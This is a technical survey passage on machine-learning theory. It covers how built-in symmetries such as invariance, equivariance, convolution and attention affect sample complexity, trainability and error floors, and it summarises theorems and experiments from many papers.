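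Wagstaff and colleagues tested the effect of the code's width by training Deep Sets networks to find the median of a set of numbers. They drew the sets at random from a uniform, Gaussian or gamma distribution. The encoder had three layers, the decoder had two, and the hidden layers had 1,000 units, so the width of the code was the main bottleneck. They trained each network on 500 batches of 32 sets and averaged the results over 500 runs.

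For every set size, the error fell as the code widened and then levelled off. The width at which it levelled off, defined as the smallest with an error within 10% of the best, grew roughly in proportion to the set size, which agrees with the theory that larger sets need wider codes. This width was always below $M$. The theorem allows this because it concerns the worst function and the worst input. These networks only had to do well on typical samples from three distributions, and a narrower code was enough.

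The researchers then tested a network with 500 inputs and a code of width 100 on sets unlike its training data. For evenly spaced numbers from 0.002 to 1 it returned 0.5006, almost exactly right. For 500 ones it returned 0.933. For 200 ones and 300 zeros, whose median is 0, it returned 0.413, much closer to the set's mean of 0.4. The network had learned a method that estimates the median of typical samples but does not work for every set.

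## Theorems on how much data a built-in symmetry saves

For learners simple enough to analyse exactly, theorems show how much data a correct built-in symmetry saves. With a finite group, each example can be worth as many examples as the group has members. With a continuous group such as the rotations, the error also falls at a faster rate as data is added. The full saving sometimes appears only with impossibly large datasets. Building in a symmetry that the target lacks causes errors that more data cannot remove.

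### A strict benefit for linear models

Earlier theorems gave tighter upper bounds on worst-case error for symmetric learners than for unconstrained ones. Tighter bounds do not prove a benefit, because ordinary training might find a symmetric function without help. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, were the first to prove that the benefit is greater than zero.

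The analysis covers linear maps from $d$ numbers to $k$ numbers, with normally distributed inputs and noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on each output. The learner fits the map by least squares, then averages it over the group to make it symmetric. Any function is the sum of a symmetric part and a part that averages to zero over the group. If transformed inputs are as likely as the originals, the squared errors of the two parts add. When the target is symmetric, the part that averages to zero is all error, and averaging removes it.

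For $n > d+1$ examples, the expected saving is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{dk - m}{n-d-1},$$

where $dk$ is the number of free weights in an unconstrained map and $m$ the number in an equivariant one. With ten inputs, ten outputs and permutation equivariance, $dk = 100$ and $m = 2$. At $n = 111$ the unconstrained fit has an error of $\sigma^2$ above the unavoidable noise, and the symmetric one has $0.02\,\sigma^2$. The unconstrained error stays 50 times larger however much data arrives. The ratio is 50 because the symmetry removes 98 of 100 weights. The group itself has 3,628,800 members, so its size does not determine the saving in a linear model.

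### Group size and dimension in kernel regression

Group size does affect the amount of data saved once the learner can fit curved functions of any complexity. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023) proved the most general result of this kind in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*. Kernel ridge regression predicts with a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and each training input, and a penalty keeps the function smooth. Averaging the similarity measure over the group makes the predictions invariant.

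In their setting the inputs lie on a smooth, bounded space $M$ without edges, such as the surface of a sphere. The target is invariant and has $s$ derivatives, in a suitable averaged sense. The error above the noise is then at most a constant times

$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2\,\mathrm{vol}(M/G)}{n}\right)^{s/(s+d/2)}.$$

Here $M/G$ is the space obtained by merging each input with its transformed versions, which together form the input's orbit. This space has volume $\mathrm{vol}(M/G)$ and dimension $d$. Tahmasebi and Jegelka also proved a matching lower bound for every possible learner, so no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

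For a finite group with $|G|$ members, the merged space has the same dimension as $M$ and $1/|G|$ of its volume, which has the same effect as multiplying $n$ by $|G|$. With the 12 rotations of a clock face, 1,000 examples are as useful as 12,000 would be without the built-in symmetry. The scaling exponent does not change. If $s = 2$ and $d = 2$, it is $2/3$, so the error at any given $n$ is $12^{2/3}$, or about 5.2, times lower.

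Invariance saves data because it leaves the learner fewer coefficients to estimate. A smooth function on $M$ is a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and the learner estimates one coefficient for each wave. Noise adds an error of about $\sigma^2/n$ to each coefficient. Invariance leaves only about one in $|G|$ of the fine waves, so the total error from noise shrinks by a factor of about $|G|$.

A continuous group can also lower the dimension $d$. Suppose the inputs are points on a sphere and the target does not change under rotation about the vertical axis. The target then depends only on latitude, so $d$ drops from 2 to 1. With $s = 2$, the exponent rises from $2/3$ to $4/5$. Cutting the error a thousandfold takes about 31,600 times the data without the symmetry and 5,600 times with it, and the gap widens as the required error gets smaller.

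In general, a symmetry reduces the dimension $d$ by the dimension of its group minus the dimension of the set of transformations that leave a typical input unchanged. Rotations in three dimensions form a three-dimensional group, so for ten points on a sphere, $d$ drops from 20 to 17. If $s = 20$, the exponent rises only from 0.67 to 0.70, and the thousandfold improvement takes 18,800 times the data instead of 31,600. The gain in rate is smaller when the problem has many other dimensions.

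### Why the gain from reordering arrives late

The group size is not always the right multiplier. In the earlier example with twenty bits, cyclic shifts reduced the number of distinct inputs by a factor of almost exactly 20, the number of shifts. Reordering reduced it by a factor of only about 50,000, far less than the $20! \approx 2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible reorderings, because many reorderings of a string of bits produce the same string.

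Inputs made of continuous numbers rarely contain exact ties, so in principle the whole factor of $d!$ is available. Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, showed that for permutations it may arrive very slowly. Their inputs are lists of $d$ numbers spread evenly over a sphere. The waves are polynomials called spherical harmonics, and a higher degree $k$ means a finer wave. The fraction of degree-$k$ waves that survive the symmetry is

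$$\gamma(k) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} t_g(k),$$

where $t_g(k)$ measures how far the transformation $g$ leaves the degree-$k$ waves in place. For the transformation that does nothing, $t_g(k) = 1$ at every degree. For all others it fades to zero as $k$ grows, which leaves $\gamma(k) = 1/|G|$ in the limit. Until the other terms have faded, the fraction is larger and the saving smaller.

How fast a term fades depends on how much its transformation moves. The term for a permutation with $c$ cycles fades like $k^{-(d-c)}$ when $c$ is large enough. Swapping two entries leaves the other $d-2$ fixed, so the swap has $d-1$ cycles and its term fades only like $1/k$. Every nontrivial cyclic shift moves all the entries and has at most $d/2$ cycles, so its term fades at least as fast as $k^{-d/2+6}$. For long lists, the gain of $d$ from shifts therefore appears early.

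With three inputs, the saving can be counted exactly. There are $2k+1$ waves of degree $k$, and $\lfloor k/3 \rfloor + 1$ of them stay the same when the inputs are reordered. At degree 3 that is 2 out of 7, a saving by a factor of 3.5. At degree 30 it is 11 out of 61, a factor of about 5.5, and the factor approaches $3! = 6$ as $k$ grows.

The same count for ten inputs, where the limit is $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$, gives:

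| Finest degree fitted | All waves | Waves that ignore order | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 935 | 8 | 117 |
| 10 | 140,998 | 72 | 1,958 |
| 100 | 8.2 trillion | 12 million | about 670,000 |
| 1,000 | $5.7 \times 10^{21}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{15}$ | about 3.0 million |

A learner needs at least roughly as many examples as it has coefficients to estimate. To get four fifths of the full $d!$ saving, an order-blind learner would have to fit about two quadrillion coefficients. The saving is still very large at realistic sizes, since an order-blind learner that stops at degree 10 fits 72 coefficients instead of 140,998. Bietti and colleagues similarly use bounds to show that a gain of order $(d/2+1)!/2$ arrives much sooner than the full $d!$.

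Their experiments used up to 5,000 training examples. On a target that does not depend on the order of its six inputs, the kernel with full permutation invariance saved more data than kernels with smaller groups built in. They also tested twelve inputs divided into blocks, with separate cyclic shifts inside each block. Six blocks of two give 64 transformations, and two blocks of six give 36. Despite having more transformations, the blocks of two needed more training examples before the improvement appeared, because a transformation that swaps one pair leaves the other ten inputs unchanged.

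Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021) instead analysed the case where the number of inputs $d$ grows with the dataset. *Invariant Kernels* (2025) summarises their result as a reduction in the number of examples needed by a factor of $d^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ depends on the group and equals 1 for cyclic shifts. For 100 inputs, learning a quadratic function takes on the order of 100 examples with shift invariance and 10,000 without. Even for groups whose size grows exponentially with $d$, the reduction factor in this regime may be only a power of $d$.

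In both analyses, rough functions of many inputs remain hard to learn. If the learner can assume only that small changes in the input cause proportionately small changes in the output, the error falls like $n^{-2/(d+1)}$ with or without a finite symmetry. The symmetry reduces the data needed to reach a given error, but with 20 inputs, halving that error still takes about 1,450 times as much data.

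### Fewer examples do not mean easy training

The results so far cover how many examples are needed but leave open how much computation it takes to find the right function. Kiani, Le and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* that symmetry does not make small neural networks easy to learn by gradient descent.

They used a standard model in which the learner sees the data only through queries. In each query, it chooses a function $g$ and receives the average of $g(x)\,y$ over the data, accurate to within a tolerance $\tau$, where $y$ is the correct output for $x$. Gradient descent on squared error fits this model, because the labels affect the gradient for each weight only through such an average. If learning needs exponentially many such queries, gradient descent needs exponentially many steps or weights, or exponentially precise averages.

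One of the hard families that Kiani and colleagues studied consists of functions on graphs. Each function is defined by a set of numbers $S$ and outputs whether an odd number of nodes have a neighbour count in $S$. A network with one message-passing layer and a small multilayer perceptron can compute any of these functions. But two functions with different sets $S$ agree on about half of all random graphs, so a function with the wrong $S$ is almost uncorrelated with the target, and the gradient contains almost no information about how to improve the guess. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with a power of the number of nodes. They proved similar results for families of convolutional networks and for networks averaged over groups of permutations.

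Learning a yes/no function of $n$ bits that is unchanged by a group $G$ of transformations takes at least about $2^n/|G|$ queries at a fixed tolerance. Cyclic shifts only reduce $2^n$ to $2^n/n$, which for 50 bits is still more than 22 trillion. The bound drops to about $\sqrt{n}$ queries if the order of the bits doesn't matter at all, because there are then only $n+1$ classes of input. For graphs with $n$ nodes, reordering the nodes gives $n!$ transformations, but there are $2^{n^2}$ possible tables of connections, so the bound remains exponential.

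These bounds apply to learning every function in a family, including the hardest one. The target in a real problem may be much easier to learn. The theorems rule out only a general guarantee based on symmetry alone.

### The cost of making a function symmetric

Enforcing a symmetry can also take a lot of computation, because the number of reorderings to average over grows quickly with the number of inputs. *Sample-efficient Bayesian Optimisation Using Known Invariances* (2024) proposes averaging over a smaller subgroup instead. On a test function with six inputs, this kept much of the saving in data and halved the computing time.

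Tahmasebi and Weber (2025), in *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, studied how few transformed copies of a function can be averaged to make it symmetric. Their learner is given an arbitrary function and can only combine transformed copies of it, with weights fixed in advance. If the class of possible functions is rich enough, exact invariance requires all $|G|$ copies, one for each transformation in the group $G$. For reorderings of $d$ inputs, polynomials of degree $d(d+1)/2 - 1$ are already rich enough. Any scheme that omits a transformation or weights the copies unequally leaves some polynomial in the class not exactly invariant.

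Approximate invariance needs only about $(\log|G|)/\varepsilon$ copies, made with randomly chosen transformations, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of the squared asymmetry that may remain. For one fixed function, averaging over $N$ random copies cuts the expected squared asymmetry by a factor of $N$. The logarithm comes from requiring the guarantee to hold for every function in the class at once. With ten inputs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the constants in the bound give about 400 copies instead of 3,628,800.

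This is a limit on averaging with fixed weights over a finite group. It does not apply to Deep Sets or to sorting the inputs, both of which give exact invariance in a single run.

*Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances* (Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues, 2026) gives a polynomial-time method for regression with exact invariance under any known group, finite or infinite. The method writes the unknown function as a weighted sum of $r$ fixed basis functions and estimates the coefficients from the data. It then finds the closest set of coefficients that a small number of chosen transformations leave unchanged. A function unchanged by two transformations is also unchanged by any combination of them. For example, every reordering of a list can be built by combining two moves, swapping the first two items and moving every item along by one place, with the last item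 moving to the front. Two constraints are therefore enough for a list of any length.

An earlier algorithm by the same researchers relied on the fact that a finite group always has a generating set of at most $\log_2|G|$ members, but an infinite group may have no finite generating set. The new algorithm draws transformations at random and keeps one only if it rules out some function that those already kept allow. Each one it keeps lowers the dimension of the remaining space by at least one, so it never keeps more than $r$. The result is consistent with Tahmasebi and Weber's lower bound, which concerns averaging with few terms, because the algorithm instead solves for the nearest symmetric function. It is also consistent with the hardness of training networks, because here the basis functions are fixed and only their coefficients change.

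The method reaches the best possible error when the function space is finite-dimensional. For the smooth functions in Tahmasebi and Jegelka's theorem, its guarantee only matches the rate of a learner without the symmetry. Soleymani and colleagues leave open whether any polynomial-time method can also achieve the full saving in data.

### The error floor from a false symmetry

All of these savings assume that the target has the symmetry. A classifier whose output doesn't change under rotation must give a 6 and an upside-down 6 the same label, and an upside-down 6 is a 9. If each digit makes up a tenth of the images, such a classifier can do no better than label all the 6s and 9s as 6 or all as 9, so it mislabels at least a tenth of all images.

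Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, proved the general form. An invariant classifier gives one label to each orbit, so its best choice is the most common label there, and it gets everything else in the orbit wrong:

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \sum_{\text{orbits } O} \Big( p(O) - \max_y\, p(O, y) \Big),$$

where $p(O)$ is the probability of an input from the orbit and $p(O,y)$ the probability that it also has label $y$. (For continuous inputs the sum becomes an integral.) If 6s were 12% of the images and 9s were 8%, the floor would be 8%. A sufficiently flexible invariant network can reach the floor, so the bound is tight.

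When the output is a number, an invariant model's best prediction is the average target in each orbit, and the floor on its squared error is the variance of the target within orbits. For two equally likely inputs in one orbit with targets 3 and 5, the best prediction is 4 and the squared error is 1. For an equivariant model, the floor is the variance of the targets after undoing the transformation on each one. Suppose four equally likely inputs are quarter-turns of one another and the correct output is always an arrow of length 1 pointing north. An invariant model can fit this exactly. For an equivariant model, turning the four targets back gives arrows in four directions that average to zero, so the best it can do is output an arrow of length zero, with a squared error of 1.

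Wang and colleagues tested the digit example with a network built to ignore quarter-turns and reflections. On printed digits it scored 92.5%, compared with 96.6% for an ordinary convolutional network. Almost all of the loss was on 6s and 9s, where its accuracy was 63% and 76%. The network exceeded the theoretical ceiling of 90% because in some fonts a rotated 9 is not quite a 6. On handwritten digits the largest loss was on 2s, where accuracy fell from 98.6% to 91.8%, since a reflected 2 can look like a 5.

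A built-in symmetry can also do harm when the transformed inputs never occur in the data, even though the error floor is then zero. In a simulated robot task, the correct action was to push a red cube left and a yellow triangle right. The two sides of the workspace were different shades of grey, so mirror images of these scenes did not occur. A network with mirror symmetry had to learn the shades to tell left from right, and it succeeded 71.5% of the time, against 99.5% for an ordinary convolutional network.

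### Slightly false symmetries and the size of the dataset

Many real symmetries are nearly true, and then the sample size decides whether to build them in. Mohammad, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *The Symmetry Budget*, solved this trade-off exactly for linear maps from $d$ numbers to $d$ numbers, where the symmetry is cyclic shifts. The target is a convolution plus a violation of squared size $\varepsilon^2$. An unconstrained layer has $d^2$ weights, and each adds an error of about $\sigma^2/n$ from noise. A convolution has $d$ weights and a floor of $\varepsilon^2$. The two have equal error at

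$$n^* = \frac{\sigma^2\, d(d-1)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The false symmetry helps with fewer than $n^*$ examples and hurts with more. With $d = 12$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives 3,300 examples, and the median over 40 simulated runs was 3,357. The formula was less accurate when the violation was large and the crossover came early. At $\varepsilon = 0.8$ it gives 52 examples, while the median was 70.

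When a symmetry is partly broken and the violation has no structure of its own, sharing only some of the weights is never the best choice. Each of the $d(d-1)$ weights that the symmetry removes accounts, on average, for an equal share of the violation and adds the same estimation error, so it is best to keep either all of them or none. Mohammad and colleagues add a correction proportional to $u(1-u)$, where $u$ is the fraction of weights the layer keeps. They describe it as convex, but it is concave, which rules out a best point in the middle, so their conclusion stands. In all 60 combinations of $n$ and $\varepsilon$ that they simulated, one of the two extremes had the lowest error.

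Partial sharing can work best when the target nearly has a smaller symmetry. In another simulation, most of the violation still respected shifts by three places. The full convolution was best up to about 50 examples, the layer that shared weights only across shifts by three places from about 80 to 2,500, and the unconstrained layer from about 5,000. Petrache and Trivedi (2023), in *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance*, derived error bounds for partial and approximate symmetries in much more general models, but such bounds do not give an exact crossover.

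### What carries over to trained networks

The error floor from a false symmetry applies to any network, however large and however trained, because it follows from the set of functions the architecture can represent. The hardness results also apply directly to networks. The savings in data are less certain. Tahmasebi and Jegelka point out that some neural networks behave like kernels, in particular very wide ones whose internal features barely change during training, and the theorem is informative about those. It doesn't cover networks that learn their own features. An unconstrained network of that kind might learn part of the symmetry from the data, as Elesedy and Zaidi warned, which would shrink the advantage of building it in.

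Some theory covers networks that are not kernels. *Statistical Learning Guarantees for Group-Invariant Barron Functions* (2025) studies two-layer networks and shows that the invariant class is no more complex than the unconstrained one, with no assumption about the data distribution. *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2025) gives tighter error bounds for equivariant models, even when the data are not evenly spread over the transformations. Both results are upper bounds on error, so neither establishes a saving of $|G|$ in a trained network.

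Small experiments agree qualitatively with the theorems but do not confirm their numbers. Mohammad and colleagues trained two-layer nonlinear networks with $\varepsilon = 0.4$. The symmetric network had lower error at 800 examples (0.024 against 0.032) but higher error at 3,200 (0.023 against 0.011), so the crossover also occurs outside linear models.

*Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) tested the group-size factor. Networks with 1,185 weights each learned to classify points in a ring whose labels alternate like petals, with rotational symmetry of order 1 to 12, and the experiment measured how many examples they needed to reach 80% accuracy. If the theory carried over, the saving would grow in proportion to the order of the symmetry, giving a slope of 1 on logarithmic scales. The estimated slope was 1.28, but the more cautious confidence interval runs from −0.63 to 1.72,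 and a repeat with a finer grid of sample sizes gave −0.82, so the experiment is too noisy to confirm or refute the factor. The clearest finding was that averaging over rotations by the wrong angle did worse than using no symmetry, even though it took the same computation and as many rotated copies as averaging by the correct angle.

Adly also trained an unconstrained network on all the rotated copies at once, averaging its outputs before computing the loss. With the same averaging at test time, it matched the symmetric network exactly at every epoch, as it had to, because the two networks then perform the same computation. Without averaging at test time, it failed to reach 80% in cases where the symmetric network succeeded.

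## Theorems comparing convolutional and fully connected networks

A wide enough fully connected network can represent any convolutional one by setting the unneeded weights to zero and giving equal values to the weights that a convolution would share. Expressive capacity therefore cannot explain why convolutional networks learn many image tasks from fewer examples. A lower bound on the number of examples a fully connected network needs cannot explain it either if the bound allows every possible training method, because one such method is to search only among the weights that amount to a convolution. The explanation has to involve the architecture and the training algorithm together.

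### Why gradient descent ignores the positions of pixels

Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) based their proof in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* on a symmetry of training. If every image in the training and test sets undergoes the same rotation, a fully connected network trained by gradient descent does exactly as well as before. The rotation acts on the list of pixel values, not on the picture. An image with 1,000 pixels is a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, and rotating that space mixes the pixel values, so a photograph usually ends up looking like noise. Reflecting the space or shuffling the pixels also leaves the network's performance unchanged.

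In the first section's two-weight model, training from zero weights on the input $(1,1)$ with target 2 gave a prediction of 1 at the test input $(1,0)$. Rotating both inputs clockwise by 45 degrees moves the training input to $(\sqrt2, 0)$ and the test input to $(1/\sqrt2, -1/\sqrt2)$. Gradient descent then reaches the weights $(\sqrt2, 0)$, and the prediction at the test input is again 1.

The first layer of a fully connected network computes $Wx$. If one training run uses inputs $x$ and first-layer weights $W$, and another uses rotated inputs $Rx$ and first-layer weights $WR^{\mathsf T}$, then $WR^{\mathsf T}Rx = Wx$, so everything after the first layer is the same in both runs. The first-layer gradient rotates in the same way, so the weights of the two runs keep this relation after every training step. Gaussian starting weights are as likely to be $WR^{\mathsf T}$ as $W$, so training on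 the original inputs and training on the rotated inputs are statistically identical at any depth and width. The argument fails for a convolutional network because a rotation generally turns a small sliding filter into something that is no longer one.

The property holds for stochastic gradient descent, with or without momentum and weight decay. It holds only in part for the optimisers Adam and AdaGrad, which scale the step for each weight separately. With these, shuffling the pixels or flipping their signs makes no difference, but a general rotation does.

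### A proof with one bright pixel

Li and colleagues first considered a very small task in which an image has $d$ pixels, all zero except one, which is $+1$ or $-1$. The label is the sign of that pixel. A convolution with a one-pixel filter, followed by a sum over all positions, has a single weight and can learn the rule from one example.

For the fully connected network, predictions can depend only on the training labels and the inner products between images, because rotations leave only inner products unchanged. (An inner product multiplies matching entries of two lists and adds the results.) Two images whose nonzero pixels are in different places have an inner product of zero. With fewer than $d/2$ training examples, at least half of all test images have their nonzero pixel in a place that no training image used. Their inner products with the training images are all zero, whether the pixel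 is $+1$ or $-1$, so the network cannot distinguish the two cases and gets half of them wrong. Its overall error is therefore at least one quarter. For images with 1,000 pixels, 499 training examples are not enough to bring the error below 25%.

The same conclusion holds for Adam, which is equivariant to sign flips. Flipping the sign of a pixel unused in the training set leaves that set unchanged but reverses the correct answer.

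### Which half is larger

The main theorem widens the gap from order $d$ to order $d^2$. The input is a list of $2d$ independent Gaussian numbers. If $u$ is the first half of the list and $v$ the second, the label is

$$y = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } \|u\| > \|v\|, \\ -1 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where the norm $\|u\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $u$.

A convolutional network that squares each entry, sums the squares in each half and weights the two totals needs a number of examples that does not depend on $d$, while a fully connected network with the rotation property needs on the order of $d^2$ examples.

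The proof uses Gaussian inputs, whose distribution does not change under rotation, so the inputs carry no information about the original axes. A learner with the rotation property that succeeds on this task must also succeed on every rotated version of it, and only the labels distinguish the versions. These versions include a family with $d(d-1)/2$ free angles. Each label supplies at most one bit, so the number of examples must grow in proportion to the number of angles. For two colour channels of $32 \times 32$ pixels, $d = 1{,}024$ and there are 523,776 angles.

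The result covers every choice of learning rate, momentum and weight decay at once. In 2004, Andrew Ng used rotations to prove a weaker kind of gap, but his technique left open whether a task that is hard for one training procedure might be easy for another.

In a regression version, the target is a weighted sum of squares, and the learner receives its value instead of a yes/no label. Rotation can turn this target into every kind of quadratic function, and with 100 inputs these functions have 5,050 coefficients. A fully connected network then needs more than 4,500 examples to reduce the squared error to a tenth of what always predicting zero would give, while a convolutional network needs at most 100.

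The result for Adam is weaker. The task is to tell images with two adjacent white pixels from images whose two white pixels have one black pixel between them. Any learner that ignores the order of the pixels needs at least $d/10$ examples to reach an error of one quarter, while a convolutional network learns the rule perfectly from about nine examples with 99% probability.

Li and colleagues also tried the norm comparison on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. They relabelled each image by whether its first colour channel had a larger norm than its second. Convolutional networks consistently did better than fully connected ones on both the photographs and Gaussian noise, so the gap is not confined to Gaussian inputs. By the sizes they give, the three-layer convolutional network had roughly 1,300 weights and the fully connected one about 131 million. The experiment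 is weak evidence about object recognition, because the labelling rule was chosen to suit a small filter followed by an average.

### A signal that can sit in any patch

Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) objected in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* that comparing two halves of an input is unlike most vision tasks. A photograph gets the label "cat" because of one region, which can be anywhere in the image, and the background is mostly irrelevant.

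Their task divides the input into $k$ patches of $d$ numbers each. The signal is an unknown pattern of $d$ numbers with Euclidean length 1. Each example has a label of $+1$ or $-1$. The pattern, multiplied by the label, appears in one random patch, and Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ is added to the whole input. The network has to recover the label.

They compared three networks with $k$ hidden units each. In the fully connected network, every unit takes in the whole input. In a locally connected network, each unit takes in one patch and has its own weights, which builds in locality but not weight sharing. In the convolutional network, each unit takes in one patch and all units share the same $d$ weights. For 100 patches of 25 numbers, and ignoring noise, constants and logarithms, the theorems give:

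| Network | Weights | Examples needed, at least | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 250,000 | $k^2d$ = 250,000 | not given |
| Locally connected | 2,500 | $kd$ = 2,500 | $k(k+d)$ = 12,500 |
| Convolutional | 25 | not given | $k+d$ = 125 |

Locality therefore saves a factor of at least 20 (250,000 against 12,500), and weight sharing saves another factor of at least 20 (2,500 against 125).

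The lower bounds come from splitting the task into 100 subtasks, one for each position of the signal. Only about one example in 100 is useful for each subtask. The fully connected network has to find the signal's direction in 2,500 dimensions for each position, and finding it for one position barely helps with the others, so it needs about 2,500 useful examples for each of the 100 positions. The locally connected network also has to solve 100 separate problems, but each has only 25 dimensions. In the convolutional network, every example improves the same 25 weights.

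The rotation argument still applies within patches. Rotating each patch separately does not affect how well a locally connected network learns, so it gains nothing from the same pattern appearing in every patch. Rotating all patches in the same way does not affect how well the convolutional network learns in this task. The convolutional network uses the division into patches but not the arrangement of pixels inside them.

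The upper bounds come from a specific training procedure with two gradient steps. With these numbers, the first step gives the shared filter a correlation of very roughly 0.2 with the true pattern. That is enough for a threshold to suppress most of the patches containing only noise, and the second step then recovers the pattern. Lahoti and colleagues attribute the extra $k$ in $k+d$ to this analysis, although gradient descent may actually need it. The task has only one signal per image, always aligned with the grid of patches. Lahoti and colleagues leave images with several signals to future work.

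### When the gap is in computation

The theorems so far concern how many training examples a network needs. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, proved that training can also fail because there is no usable gradient. Their inputs are strings of $n$ bits, and the label depends on about $\log n$ consecutive bits. A convolutional network of moderate size learns any such rule by gradient descent in time polynomial in $n$.

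The theorem for the fully connected network uses a rule that depends on whether a block of consecutive bits has an odd or even number of ones. The random starting weights have no preferred order of the inputs, so this rule is as hard to learn as one that depends on the same number of bits scattered anywhere. With 1,000 bits and a block of 10, there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ possible sets of positions, and the gradient has to be nearly zero for almost all of them. On average over the starting weights, the squared gradient for any first-layer weight is below $4 \times 10^{-22}$, which gives training almost no guidance. Only a network of size about $n^{\log n}$, where $n$ is the number of input bits, could avoid this problem.

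This gap is due entirely to locality. The relevant block is always in the same place, so weight sharing plays no part, and the proof also works for locally connected networks. In an experiment with rows of handwritten digits, the label was the parity of the three central digits. The convolutional and locally connected networks did well at every row length, and the locally connected network did better of the two. The fully connected network did no better than chance when the row had 19 digits.

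Malach and Shalev-Shwartz then made the label depend on the first, middle and last digits. On short rows, the fully connected network now did much better than the other two, whose filters covered only three neighbouring digits. On long rows, all three did poorly. Locality helped only when the relevant digits were close together.

### Attention and relevant inputs that move

Locality does not help when the relevant parts of the input are far apart and change from one example to the next. Attention suits this case because it computes its weights from the input. Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?*, studied sequences of $N$ tokens, each a list of $d$ numbers. The output at each position depends on only $q$ tokens, and the input specifies which ones.

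A one-layer transformer with at least $q$ attention heads (separate copies of the attention operation) learns the task from a number of examples that barely depends on $N$, the number of tokens. With fewer heads, it cannot learn the task from any amount of data. A fully connected network needs at least on the order of $Nd$ examples, where $d$ is the number of values in each token, even with unlimited computation. For 1,000 tokens of 10 values each, that is about 10,000 examples. Recurrent networks need a number of examples that grows as a power of $N$, unless every output depends on the same tokens.

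The comparison assumes a position code that makes the right tokens easy to look up. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues expect earlier layers to learn such a code in practice, and their lower bounds for the other networks hold for any processing of the same information. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters* (2025) gives a related result about network size instead of data. It shows that a two-head transformer can learn the XOR of a few of $d$ inputs with a number of weights that grows as a power of $\log d$, while feedforward networks need a number proportional to $d$.

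### From Gaussian noise to photographs

The $d^2$ bound applies only to inputs that contain no information about which pixels belong together. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. This pattern remains after shuffling, so a fully connected network could in principle work out from the images alone which pixels are close. Ingrosso and Goldt found in 2022 that localised filters can emerge in fully connected networks when the inputs have suitable non-Gaussian statistics. The rotation property still holds on photographs, but the bound that Li and colleagues derived from it does not.

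Correlations between positions also change how much weight sharing helps. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, trained convolutional and locally connected networks to imitate a fixed convolutional network that acts on $P$ positions. When the positions are independent, both networks follow the same error curve, but the locally connected network needs exactly $P$ times as many examples, because each example updates a shared filter $P$ times and each separate filter only once.

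When the positions are correlated and the labels are noisy, the locally connected network can have a lower final error than the convolutional one. A shared filter's errors at correlated positions are similar and add up, while the errors of separate filters partly cancel. With six positions, a correlation of 0.5 and the same small learning rate for both networks, Mori and Weber's formulas predict that the convolutional network's final error is about 3.2 times that of the locally connected one. When the learning rate is tuned separately for each network, the locally connected network is better in short runs with strong correlation, and the convolutional one is better in long runs. Their model assumes the same correlation between every pair of positions, but in photographs the correlation weakens with distance.

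They found a smaller benefit from choosing the right filter size. With $D$ features at each position, a filter that matches the target's size needs a number of examples proportional to $D$, and a larger one needs on the order of $D \log D$. The larger filter can hold the solution in several shifted positions, and training stalls until random differences in the starting weights favour one of them. For kernel methods, Favero and colleagues showed in 2021 that the scaling exponent depends on locality but not on translation invariance. This agrees with the constant-factor savings that Tahmasebi and Jegelka proved for finite groups.

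Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026) link these theorems most closely to real images in *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?*. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ can settle only where the curvature of the loss is at most about $2/\eta$. They showed that this limits each hidden unit's weights, strictly if the unit responds to many patches and loosely if it responds to few. A network can therefore memorise noise if single units can pick out single training inputs. Fully connected networks can do this easily when the inputs lie on a high-dimensional sphere, and existing guarantees for them give no useful bound there. Small patches are harder to separate from one another, and Liang and colleagues proved that the gap between training and test error then shrinks at least roughly as fast as $n^{-1/6}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, so halving the guaranteed gap takes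 64 times as much data.

Small patches do not guarantee generalisation. Liang and colleagues constructed datasets whose patches are easy to isolate, on which a patch-based network fits the training data perfectly without learning anything general. They measured patches from CIFAR-10 and found them tightly concentrated and hard to isolate, which favours convolutional networks. The proof covers only two-layer networks. In a deeper network, each layer's patches come from the layer below and change during training, and the theory does not yet describe how.

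## Experiments that change only the architecture on sequence tasks

Most of the theorems so far cover shallow networks or simplified training. Experiments can test full-sized networks by training them on the same data and changing only the architecture. Sequences suit this kind of test because two common designs process them differently. A recurrent network works only from its fixed-size state, while a transformer keeps the whole input available but must compute each output in a fixed number of layers.

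The difference matters most for state tracking, which means following something that changes at each step, such as the board in a chess game or a variable's value as a program runs.

### Three ways to teach a running total

In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) measured how many examples different networks need to learn two state-tracking tasks. In modular addition, the network receives a list of numbers and outputs the remainder when their sum is divided by a fixed number, the modulus. In permutation composition, each input stands for one of the 120 ways to reorder five items, and the network outputs the single reordering that results from applying them all in turn.

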